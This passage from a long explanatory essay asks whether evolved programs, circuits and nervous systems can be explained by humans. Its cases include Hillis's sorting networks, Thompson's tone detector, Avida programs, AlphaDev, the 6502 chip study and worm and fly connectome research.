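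Hillis bred 65,536 networks at a time, for up to 5,000 generations. The networks occupied a grid, and each mated with a near neighbour. A good network usually appeared early, and its variants spread across the grid until they met variants of a different, equally good network. Crosses between the two kinds failed, and progress stopped. The best network from these runs had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design.

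The tests were also too easy. After a few generations almost every network passed most of them, so they no longer separated good networks from mediocre ones. Hillis therefore bred the tests as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it earned a point for every list that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When one flawed kind of network became common, the lists that exposed its flaw multiplied, and that kind of network lost its advantage. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons, fewer than Shapiro's but one more than Green's.

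So evolution did not beat the best human design, Green's, although some accounts suggest it did. Kelly's *Out of Control* presents the experiment as evolution surpassing "ordinary human skills", which is fair only if Green's skill was more than ordinary. Hillis gave all the networks the same first 32 comparisons, taken from the best human designs, and randomised only the rest, whereas Kelly writes that every program began as random instructions. In 2016, in Web of Stories' *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, Hillis claimed only that the programs got "much better" once the tests evolved too.

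### Proving a network right without knowing why it works

A smaller network, which sorts four numbers with five comparisons, shows the difference between verifying a network and explaining it. It compares positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3, each time putting the smaller number on the left.

The first two comparisons each sort one pair. The third compares the smaller numbers of the two pairs, so the smallest of the four ends up in position 1. The fourth compares the larger numbers, so the largest ends up in position 4. Only the middle two can still be out of order, and the fifth comparison sorts them.

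One can prove that the network works without noticing any of this. Testing it on all 2^4 = 16 lists of zeros and ones is enough, by the zero-one principle, the theorem Hillis relied on.

| Starting lists | After four comparisons | After five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 1100, 0011 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 | 0101 | 0011 |
| 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 0111 | 0111 |
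| 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |

All 16 come out sorted. Without the fifth comparison, four of them would not, and the network would also fail on some lists of ordinary numbers. For example, the first four comparisons leave the list 1, 3, 2, 4 unchanged. Replacing every number above 2 with a one and the rest with zeros turns this list into 0101, one of the four failures. The four-comparison version would still score 75 per cent under Hillis's scoring, so evolution could find it and then improve it.

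For 16 inputs a computer can run all 65,536 tests, and the proof is just as good. Explaining how the network sorts is harder to scale up. The usual opening of 32 comparisons is easy to explain. Its four rounds of eight work like a knockout tournament, leaving the smallest number in first place and the largest in last. Hillis gave no comparable explanation of the comparisons that evolution added.

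### A circuit that measured time while standing still

The best-known puzzle to come out of evolutionary search is a hardware circuit. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes how he evolved it at the University of Sussex to tell a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz. He used a chip with a grid of simple logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. The circuit could use up to 100 cells and had no clock, and many people thought the task couldn't be done. Each cell reacts in less than 5 billionths of a second, whereas one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long.

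Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which specified a circuit. He loaded each circuit onto the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts, each at one of two tones. Its score was the difference between its average output voltage during one tone and during the other. Earlier attempts had failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements didn't raise the score. The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit roughly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

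Thompson then tried to find out which of the 100 cells mattered. About half had no wired path to the output, but he tested them all. A program picked cells at random, fixed each one at a constant value, and kept every change that did no harm. Thirty-two cells remained unfixed. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

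In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell studied the circuit with almost every method available to an electronic engineer. They fed it unusual inputs, monitored its power consumption, tapped its internal signals, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips and examined its ancestors. They found that the output changes only just after the input drops from high to low, and depends on how long the input had been high, which is 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher one. While the input is high, all switching in the circuit stops. Yet the output is correct within a fifth of a microsecond after the input drops, so something must have kept a trace of the elapsed time.

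Thompson and Layzell found that when the input drops, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted. Two other parts turn this difference into a steady output, relying on precise delays in the signals between them. The unconnected cells lie along the route of those signals, and disturbing them has much the same effect as changing the delays. The starting state of the oscillation remained unexplained. Thompson and Layzell guessed that charge slowly builds up or leaks away somewhere in the chip, but they couldn't be sure because neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit reproduced the effect.

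This explanation is partial because it lacks a fact about silicon, rather than about how the circuit fits together. The circuit supports Hillis less than its reputation suggests, because better instruments might fill the gap. But it does suggest that a wiring diagram may not be enough to explain a brain. Designers normally prevent components from interacting except through their connections, whereas evolution can exploit any physical effect that improves the score. Even the partial explanation was useful, because it showed that the circuit resets itself on every pulse and is therefore very unlikely to go wrong after weeks of normal running. A few seconds of testing could never have established that.

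Retellings have made the circuit sound more mysterious and fragile than it was. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, Taubes writes that how it works "borders on the incomprehensible" and that Thompson's creations stopped working if the temperature changed by a few degrees. But Thompson found that the tone detector worked perfectly over the whole 10-degree range it encountered while evolving. When he moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations removed the remaining errors.

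Layzell had less success explaining another set of evolved circuits, oscillators, which produce a regularly repeating signal. In a 2002 paper quoted in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), he and Jon Bird wrote that it had "proved difficult to clarify exactly how these circuits" worked.

### Following evolved code step by step

Evolved programs should be easier to understand than evolved circuits. A digital computer carries out each instruction exactly, so an investigator can rerun an evolved program and watch everything it does.

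John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, bred formulas to determine which of two intertwined spirals a point lay on, given its position. Starting with 10,000 random formulas, he evolved one that classified all of the roughly 200 points correctly. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* prints the formula, which is full of nested sines and conditions. Twice it divides a number by itself, which equals 1, and five times it adds −0.125 to −0.16 instead of using −0.285. Kelly calls the formula incomprehensible, even for a mathematician, but also reports that Koza went back through its ancestors and eventually traced how it tackled the problem. Its method was laborious and roundabout.

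Koza's scoring did not reward short formulas. When he rewarded brevity from the start, he got simple formulas that worked badly. He had some evidence that evolving a solution first and trimming it afterwards works better. Some of the mess in evolved programs may therefore be removable, and a person could try to explain the trimmed version.

The ecologist Tom Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself and let it mutate overnight in a simulated world called Tierra. He hoped for a version with 75 instructions, but by morning he had one with only 22. *Evolving Parallel Computation* explains that such programs shrink because shorter ones take less time to copy. Ray told Kelly, in *Out of Control*, that he was "completely baffled" at first, but he then understood the program well enough to publish its basic algorithm. A student who read his description tried to write such a program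 by hand and could not get below 31 instructions.

In a later run, Ray gave programs computer time in proportion to their size, and a 36-instruction program appeared that got twice its share. It measured its own length correctly, then doubled the result by shifting the binary digits one place to the left. The trick is easy to explain, though few programmers would have thought of it.

### Which instructions matter, and what they do

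In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues kept a complete record of how a difficult function evolved (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*). They used Avida, another world of self-copying programs, and gave extra running time to any program that computed one of nine logical functions. The hardest, EQU, takes two strings of zeros and ones and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

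A person can build EQU from five NANDs. Let x = NAND(A, B). Then

y = NAND(NAND(A, x), NAND(B, x))

is 1 wherever A and B differ, and NAND(y, y) reverses this to give EQU. The researchers' own shortest program for the job had 19 instructions.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one of these, Lenski and colleagues followed the line of descent through 111 generations in which the program changed. Forty-five of the changes helped, 48 made no difference and 18 did harm. The last harmful change destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers undid the harmful change, EQU disappeared.

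They then replaced each of the program's 60 instructions in turn with one that did nothing, and found that EQU depended on 35 of them. They now had a list of the parts that mattered and a full history, but no explanation of how the 35 instructions work together. Such lists can also be wrong. Another evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions, two fewer than the best human-written version, but it had some redundancy, so an instruction could look unnecessary because others would do its work if it was missing.

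Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) fully explained a different Avida program in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*. Their programs gained running time by following a trail of food across a grid, with a cue at each bend. A program could detect the end of the trail only by stepping off it, so the researchers assumed that one wasted step was unavoidable. But in one of 50 populations, a program evolved that wasted no steps on trails that turned right. It turned round before stepping off the end and went back the way it had come.

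To find out how, they logged every instruction as the program ran. The crucial part of the 185-instruction program was a loop of 16 instructions. On each pass, the program turns right and reads the cue beneath it as a number: 0 for plain food, 2 for a right bend and 4 for a left bend. It then skips that many instructions. If the number is 0, the next instruction turns it back to the left, so it goes straight ahead. If the number is 2, it skips that correction and heads right. If the number is 4, it also skips the forward step and rotates on the spot.

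The program also adds 1 to a counter on each pass and leaves the loop when the counter reaches a stored value. On right-turning trails the stored value is 128. The program gets this number from an instruction that records its own position, which happens to be 128. The loop therefore ends after 127 steps, which is the number of steps after the third bend in all the right-turning trails on which the program evolved. The decisive mutation had inserted an instruction earlier in the program, which moved the recording instruction to position 128.

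An engineer would avoid using an instruction's address as a distance, but the explanation is short and easy to follow. It also accounts for the program's mistakes, such as turning back before the end when the researchers lengthened a familiar right-turning trail. Deleting instructions would not have been enough to reveal the mechanism. That test classed the counting instruction as unnecessary on right-turning trails, even though the program visibly counted its steps there, because without the instruction it left the loop by another route and could still copy itself, although it wandered off the trail.

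### Explaining a network without dividing it

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer used a different method on small neural networks that he had evolved to control simulated agents. One agent had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Beer described how the network, the agent's body and its surroundings changed one another from moment to moment, rather than looking for a part of the network that recognised circles. He explained the behaviour by the states towards which the whole system moved. *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* applies the same kind of analysis to an even simpler agent, which has one distance sensor and moves past narrow and wide shapes.

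Hillis connected understanding with a hierarchy of parts, but Beer's agents show that a person can sometimes explain a system as a whole. This method probably would not work for anything like a brain, because people can picture how two or three quantities affect one another but not how thousands do.

### Sorting routines from a learning machine

AlphaDev, a system from the AI company DeepMind, is the closest comparison to Hillis's experiment because it also produced ways of sorting short lists. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned the task into a game in which each move adds one machine instruction, and a neural network learned by trial and error which moves led to fast and correct routines. These routines did not evolve, but nobody designed them either, so they are a fair test of whether people can explain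 what an automatic search finds.

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items uses 17 instructions, where the best human routine used 18. Its routine for five items uses 42 instead of 46, and its routine for four only matches the human figure of 28. The researchers could explain why two of its shortcuts work. The standard routine for three items calculates the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier comparison has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B will do. The other shortcut, for lists of eight, replaces min(A, C, D) with min(A, C), which is safe because the earlier steps guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C). Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, report that the team reverse-engineered the routines and rewrote them in C++, an ordinary programming language, for a library that millions of people use.

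Their job was easier than Hillis's because the lists were much shorter, and where a shortcut changed one step of a familiar human routine, they only had to explain that change.

### When evolution builds in parts

Koza's formula and the step-counter are both untidy, but it is unclear whether evolved designs have to be. Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* starts from the observation that living things are quite modular, while the products of evolutionary search usually have very little modularity. If researchers knew why, they would know how much they can learn about a brain from an evolved program.

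In 2005 Kashtan and Alon found one possible cause. Computer simulations that select networks for a single fixed goal usually produce tangled ones, and as *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* explains, even a network that starts out modular soon acquires connections that raise its score and make its modules less distinct. Kashtan and Alon kept changing the goal, but always to a new combination of the same smaller tasks. Their networks evolved a module for each task, and after each change they needed to rewire only the links between modules. Hillis's evolving tests kept changing the lists, but the goal of sorting any 16 numbers stayed the same, so the tests had no built-in pressure toward modules.

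Nobody knows how often natural environments change in this way. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* adds that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found a cause of modularity that works even when the goal never changes. They evolved small networks with eight inputs, like an eight-pixel eye, to report whether there was an object on both the left and the right. Half of the runs selected only for correct answers. The other half also selected for less wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections.

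Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a quantity called Q, which is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. If a network divides into two equal halves, about 50 per cent of its connections would fall inside them by chance, so a network with 92 per cent inside has a Q of 0.42. That was the typical value after 25,000 generations with a penalty on wiring, compared with 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56 per cent of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it.

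The typical network evolved with a wiring cost answered every case correctly, while the typical one evolved without it got 98 per cent right. When Clune and colleagues changed the question from "both sides" to "either side", the networks with the cost typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, later found that a wiring cost also leads to hierarchy, meaning modules within modules. Without the cost, hierarchy did not evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

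These results weaken the analogy between Hillis's programs and brains. His networks were penalised no more for comparing opposite ends of the list than for comparing neighbouring positions. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and several studies suggest that natural selection has kept the total length of wiring in nervous systems close to the minimum. So brains evolved under a pressure towards modularity that was absent from the evolution of his networks.

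But the simulated networks were tiny, and their task split naturally into two halves. When Clune and colleagues set a task that required information from all eight inputs at once, a wiring cost still increased modularity, but by less. A module is also only a smaller thing to explain, and may be as tangled inside as one of Hillis's programs.

### How the attempts turned out

| System | How people studied it | Result |
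| --- | --- | --- |
| Hillis's sorting programs | Hillis read the instructions | Unexplained |
| Bird and Layzell's oscillators | Their makers analysed them | Unexplained in detail |
| Thompson's tone detector | Measurement, simulation, rebuilding, study of ancestors | Partly explained; one physical effect unknown |
| Lenski and colleagues' EQU program | Removal of instructions, full ancestry | Partly explained; essential parts and history known |
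| Koza's spiral formula | Study of ancestors | Explained, according to Kelly |
| Ray's 22-instruction self-copier | Ray worked out its algorithm | Explained |
| Beer's agents | Analysis of the whole system's changes over time | Explained |
| Grabowski and colleagues' step-counter | Log of every instruction, removal, ancestry | Explained |
| AlphaDev's shortcuts (learned, not evolved) | Comparison with human routines | Explained |

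Of the eight evolved systems other than AlphaDev, people explained four, partly explained two and failed to explain two. These counts are not a success rate, because the cases are not a random sample. Writers retell the striking failures, so many more readers will have met Thompson's circuit as an enigma than have heard of the step-counter. But researchers also tend to publish the explanations they find and say little about the attempts they abandon, which biases the sample towards successes. They also prefer small systems, and the longest program in the table has 185 instructions.

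Hillis is right that evolution can produce things without clean parts, but Koza and Grabowski and colleagues found that people can sometimes explain them anyway. The people who succeeded with programs had advantages that no one has with a brain. They could keep every ancestor, rerun the program exactly and record each step without disturbing it. Thompson and Layzell couldn't always record their circuit without disturbing it, because tapping a signal inside the chip sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working.

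## What neuroscience has explained, and how far its methods can be trusted

Neuroscientists have had far more people, money and time to study brains than Hillis had to study his sorting programs, and nobody has explained a whole brain. That failure supports his first claim only if their methods work on systems that people can explain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods on a machine that engineers already understood.

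### A chip in place of a brain

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts of the chip that carry it out. These parts include registers, which each hold one small number, and an arithmetic unit that adds and subtracts. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Most computer science students learn this as undergraduates, so people can understand how the chip works.

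A team of enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used the resulting simulation to run ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. They could record every transistor at every moment and disable any one of them, a level of access that nobody has to a brain.

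They began with the wiring, using a program that groups neurons into types by their connections to sort the transistors in one region of the chip. It picked out transistors that store information, others that mostly reverse a signal, and others that control the registers' access to a shared line. In a brain, these groups would look like different types of cell, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups also don't show that the chip works by following instructions. The wiring map was still essential, because the simulation they studied depended on it.

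Next they disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study animals with damage to one part of the brain. They fixed each transistor in the "on" position and checked whether each of the three games could still draw its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. Those 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and a game fails if it happens to need the damaged part while it is starting up. But a neuroscientist who found that an animal needed a certain neuron for one behaviour, and not for two others, might conclude that the neuron was specialised for that behaviour. The same reasoning would lead to the mistaken conclusion that some of the chip's transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong.

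Neuroscientists also draw tuning curves, which are graphs of how a neuron's firing rate changes with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as one firing, and compared the firing rates with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses. Jonas and Kording plotted five of them, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. These transistors were probably more active at certain stages of the game, when the screen happened to be brighter or darker.

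The statistical methods had similar problems. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs had little or no correlation, yet the group as a whole was far more coordinated than independent transistors would be. Researchers have found the same pattern in neurons and taken it as a clue to how the neurons interact. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over small regions of the chip, they got rhythms that looked quite like brain waves. The rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it.

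Granger causality tests whether one region influences another by checking whether the past activity of region X improves a prediction of region Y that already uses Y's own past. The method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

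Finally, they condensed the activity of all the transistors during Space Invaders into six patterns. Two of these followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. These are important features of the chip. But a researcher who knew only that one signal ticked and another switched back and forth would still not know what the chip does with the instructions it reads.

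### Whether the chip was a fair test

One objection is that removing transistors during a whole game is a crude experiment. Starting a game takes a long sequence of operations, so a failure shows only that some step went wrong. Jonas and Kording agree that the results would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely hard to find a behaviour that uses only one process in an animal's brain. Their reply is fair for many experiments, but researchers can sometimes come close to isolating one process, for example by having a fly walk in complete darkness so that it can't use landmarks.

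A chip is also very unlike a brain. Neurons are much slower than transistors, but far more of them work at once, and a typical neuron has thousands of times as many inputs. A small team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary on the study, adds that nobody knows whether a brain has a hierarchy of modules. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be cautious about generalising from one to the other. But they argue that the chip should be easier to understand, since it is small, has one kind of component and always does the same thing in the same circumstances.

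That argument holds for most of the methods, but not all. Forty-four per cent of the chip's transistors are each essential to all three games, while most animals can lose a neuron without obvious harm. Methods that average over many similar cells may therefore suit a brain better than a chip.

The study shows that the methods can fail on something with a simple explanation, though it doesn't prove that they fail on brains. A failure to find a simple explanation of the brain is therefore weak evidence that none exists. In the invented example about Hillis's programs, the chance of missing an existing explanation was 75 per cent, and failure raised the probability that none exists from 50 to 57 per cent. If that chance were 95 per cent, failure would raise the probability only to about 51 per cent.

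The study also casts doubt on some apparent successes. Since the chip has rhythms, tuning curves and seemingly specialised parts, finding these in a brain doesn't explain how the brain works. Jonas and Kording thought better theories would have helped most. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans*, Hillis's example, is about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons by the usual count, though *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 300. John White and colleagues spent 15 years on its wiring diagram, which they published in 1986. They traced neurons with coloured pens through printed microscope pictures, combining pictures of five worms. The diagram has about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that affects another,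 and 600 gap junctions, where electrical signals pass directly between cells.

Researchers have used this diagram, along with experiments on living worms, to explain parts of the worm's behaviour. For example, neurons called AVA help make it crawl backwards. When researchers engineered worms so that light switched AVA on, the worms reversed more often. Another type, AVE, has many connections to AVA, and activating it activates AVA too. Other experiments have identified neurons that control the rhythm of crawling, and neurons that combine several smells into one signal of how attractive the smells are. But nobody has explained how the whole nervous system chooses between crawling, turning, feeding and sleeping, or how it changes when the worm learns that a smell means food.

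*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the worm's wiring diagram reveals about the signals that travel through it. The researchers engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a laser and recorded the activity of the others in the head. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, or 6 per cent, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

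These pairs often didn't match the diagram. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely than others to affect each other, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs showed no effect. Randi and colleagues also simulated signals travelling along every possible route in the wiring diagram. They scored the simulation's predictions of response size using R², which is 1 for perfect agreement. The R² was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The fit was still poor after they adjusted the strength of each connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, to match their measurements.

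Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate without wires. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it doesn't connect to directly. RID releases neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the fluid between cells, and all three types have receptors for them. In mutant worms that can't release such molecules normally, the responses were much weaker or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, and some of these signals take less than a second. Thompson's tone detector also depended on unconnected cells.

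The atlas has limits of its own. The engineered worms crawl at less than a fifth of the normal speed, and Randi and colleagues held them still during the recordings. The simulation also relied on assumptions about how quickly neurons respond, so some of its errors may come from those assumptions rather than from the wiring diagram. Drifting molecules may matter less in a large brain, where they have further to travel. Even so, the measurements predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than the wiring did.

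Simulations of the worm are still limited. The most complete one that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), has 136 neurons and 96 muscles in a simulated body and can zigzag towards a chemical. None of the simulations they reviewed includes neuropeptides. Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. They could predict the neurons' activity for up to about 20 seconds, and estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. The model in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers only a core set of neurons for moving forwards and backwards. Left alone, it settles into a state that favours moving forwards.

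Hillis was therefore right that the wiring diagram alone doesn't explain the worm, but much of the reason is what the diagram leaves out.

### How a fly knows which way it is facing

Neuroscientists have had a clearer success with the fruit fly. They can explain how a walking fly keeps track of its heading, even in the dark.

The theory came first, from work on rodents. Rats and mice have neurons that each fire most when the animal faces a certain direction. Decades ago, theorists proposed that such neurons behave as if they were arranged in a ring in order of preferred direction. Each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits neurons further round. In the version used by Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the influence between neurons j and k, which prefer directions θ_j and θ_k, is

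W = J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k).

Here J_E sets the strength of the part that depends on direction, and J_I is a general inhibition. If J_E is 4 and J_I is −1, neurons that prefer directions 60 degrees apart excite each other with a strength of 1. Neurons 120 degrees apart inhibit each other with a strength of 3, and those on opposite sides of the ring with a strength of 5. Activity in one place therefore sustains itself and suppresses activity elsewhere. This produces a single "bump" of activity, which stays in place while the animal stands still and so acts as a memory of its heading.

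The bump also has to move when the animal turns. Theorists suggested adding two more groups of neurons, one for each direction of turn. Both receive a copy of the bump from the ring, and one group sends it back shifted slightly clockwise, the other slightly anticlockwise. If a turn makes one group more active, that group pulls the bump round the ring in its direction.

Nobody has been able to check this wiring in rodents, but Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump in a doughnut-shaped part of the fly's brain. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017) write in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* that the bump had the properties the theory predicted. For example, it persisted when there was nothing to see and locked on to one landmark when the fly saw two.

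Jayaraman and other colleagues then looked for the neurons that move the bump. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017) starts from the shapes of two types of neuron. "Compass" neurons carry the bump from the doughnut to a second, handlebar-shaped structure, where it appears once on the left and once on the right. "Shift" neurons carry signals from the handlebar back to the doughnut, but signals from the left half arrive one step clockwise of where the compass neurons started, and signals from the right half arrive one step anticlockwise. The theorists had imagined this arrangement.

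If a fly turns left, the shift neurons on the left should become more active and pull the bump clockwise. (A hiker's compass needle does the same, swinging clockwise relative to her body when she turns left.) This account makes several predictions that could have turned out to be wrong:

- The shift neurons on each side should prefer turns in opposite directions. Turner-Evans and colleagues recorded from flies as they walked on a floating ball in the dark. In ten flies, the difference between the two sides' activity had an average correlation of 0.65 with how fast the fly was turning.
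- Each shift neuron should respond to the fly's heading as well as its turning, because it receives a copy of the bump.
- Activating one type of neuron should affect the other.
- During a turn, the shift neurons' bump should run slightly ahead of the compass neurons' bump.

Turner-Evans and colleagues found evidence for most of what their account required, but they had to add some inhibition to get their model to work. Finally, they blocked the shift neurons' output with a heat-sensitive mutation and confirmed that the compass neurons' activity depends on that output.

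Later studies of the wiring also supported the theory. By 2024, Noorman and colleagues could describe the fly's circuit as having the theory's key features, with the major exception that it has too few neurons. According to the theory, the bump in such a small ring should slide towards a few favoured positions. But when the researchers checked flies that had stopped walking, they found no sign of this.

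A mathematical analysis proved that the theory had underestimated small rings. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 exact values of J_E at which the favoured positions disappear and the bump can rest anywhere. For six neurons, these values are 12, 4 and 2.4. But a small ring needs precise tuning and is sensitive to noise.

This is a full explanation because it describes how the parts produce the behaviour, is short enough to follow, and predicted things nobody had yet observed. The circuit evolved, and its parts have distinct functions. So some evolved neural circuits can be explained, and a good theory can help explain them when collecting data without one may not be enough.

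The circuit is also an unusually easy case. Its neurons are physically arranged in a ring, so a researcher can watch the bump move around it under a microscope. The theory already existed, and a heading is a single number. Most of what a human brain represents is far more complex, and there is no reason to expect it to be laid out so conveniently.

### What the fly's wiring diagram can predict

Researchers have also run simulations from the fly's wiring without first having a theory of each circuit. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons and their roughly 50 million connections. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs into a total that slowly leaks away, and fires when that total passes a threshold. The wiring diagram supplied the number of synapses between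 each pair of neurons, and a separate method predicted whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the other numbers from earlier experiments and adjusted only the effect of a single synapse.

They then activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, which triggered a motor neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis to eat, as happens in real flies. To check that the wiring mattered, they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections. The motor neuron fired in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled wiring.

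The simulation got 91 per cent of its 164 testable predictions right. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the predictions were that nothing would happen. Of the 106 types of neuron activated in real flies in one experiment, only 14 made the proboscis extend. Someone who guessed "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 (87 per cent), compared with 101 for the simulation. More usefully, the simulation identified 10 of the 14 types that caused extension and gave only one false alarm. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this experiment was 84 per cent.

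Earlier research suggested that certain taste neurons attract flies to weak salt. The simulation instead predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Shiu and colleagues tested both predictions on real flies and confirmed them.

Simulated neurons are silent unless something excites them, so the simulation can't represent a neuron that works by quieting another that is normally active. It also leaves out neuropeptides. Usnea, a type of neuron that the simulation got wrong, probably relies on them.

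Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added one more piece of information, the job the circuit does. They modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The model has more than 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections, but neurons of the same type share their properties, so it has only 734 adjustable numbers. The researchers set these by gradient descent, training the model to detect movement in film clips, without using any recordings from flies.

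Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. The typical prediction of these ten was right for all 32 cell types already known to respond more to light or to dark. The versions also correctly identified the two well-known families of neurons that detect the direction of movement. The model predicted direction badly when the researchers kept the wiring but set the other numbers at random, and it also did badly when they trained it with only a rough outline of the wiring. So the wiring and the task together reveal much more than either does alone.

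A simulation can help people find an explanation, but a correct prediction is not itself one. In the fly's antenna, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons both connect directly to a neuron that starts grooming. In Shiu and colleagues' simulation, only one group activated that neuron, although the wiring diagram suggests that both would. An experiment on flies gave the same result. Shiu and colleagues then found three inhibitory neurons that seem to cancel the second group's signal. When they silenced these three in the simulation, the signal got through, but they had not yet tested this in flies. This short explanation of how a few neurons behave would have been very hard to find by looking through 50 million connections.

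A person can also analyse the wiring diagram directly. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used wiring alone to predict that six types of neuron help flies see shapes by detecting the orientation of small parts of an image. He left the prediction for others to test.

These simulations bear mainly on the first claim, because they help people explain circuits. They also give the second claim a little support. Shiu and colleagues reproduced part of a fly's behaviour by copying its wiring, without having to know in advance how the circuits worked, but feeding reflexes are a long way from intelligence.

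### Whether nervous systems divide into parts

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) modelled how activity would spread through the wiring of a fly's brain, and found that it mostly stays within small groups of neurons, so stimulating one group has little effect on the others. This modularity isn't obvious from the wiring, because a signal can get from almost any neuron to any other in a few steps. If real flies are like the model, a researcher could study one group at a time, but the result still needs testing with experiments that activate real neurons.

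The worm shows why such tests are necessary. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) used a simulation of the worm's wiring to sort neurons into groups that act together. These groups differed from those that other researchers had found in Randi and colleagues' measurements. The two studies didn't cover exactly the same neurons, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that even if a nervous system has natural parts, its wiring diagram may be a poor guide to their boundaries.

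### The virtual flies of 2026

In September 2026, researchers published a wiring diagram of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Because the diagram includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, researchers can follow signals from the brain to the nerves that move the legs. They could not do this with the earlier map of a female fly's brain.

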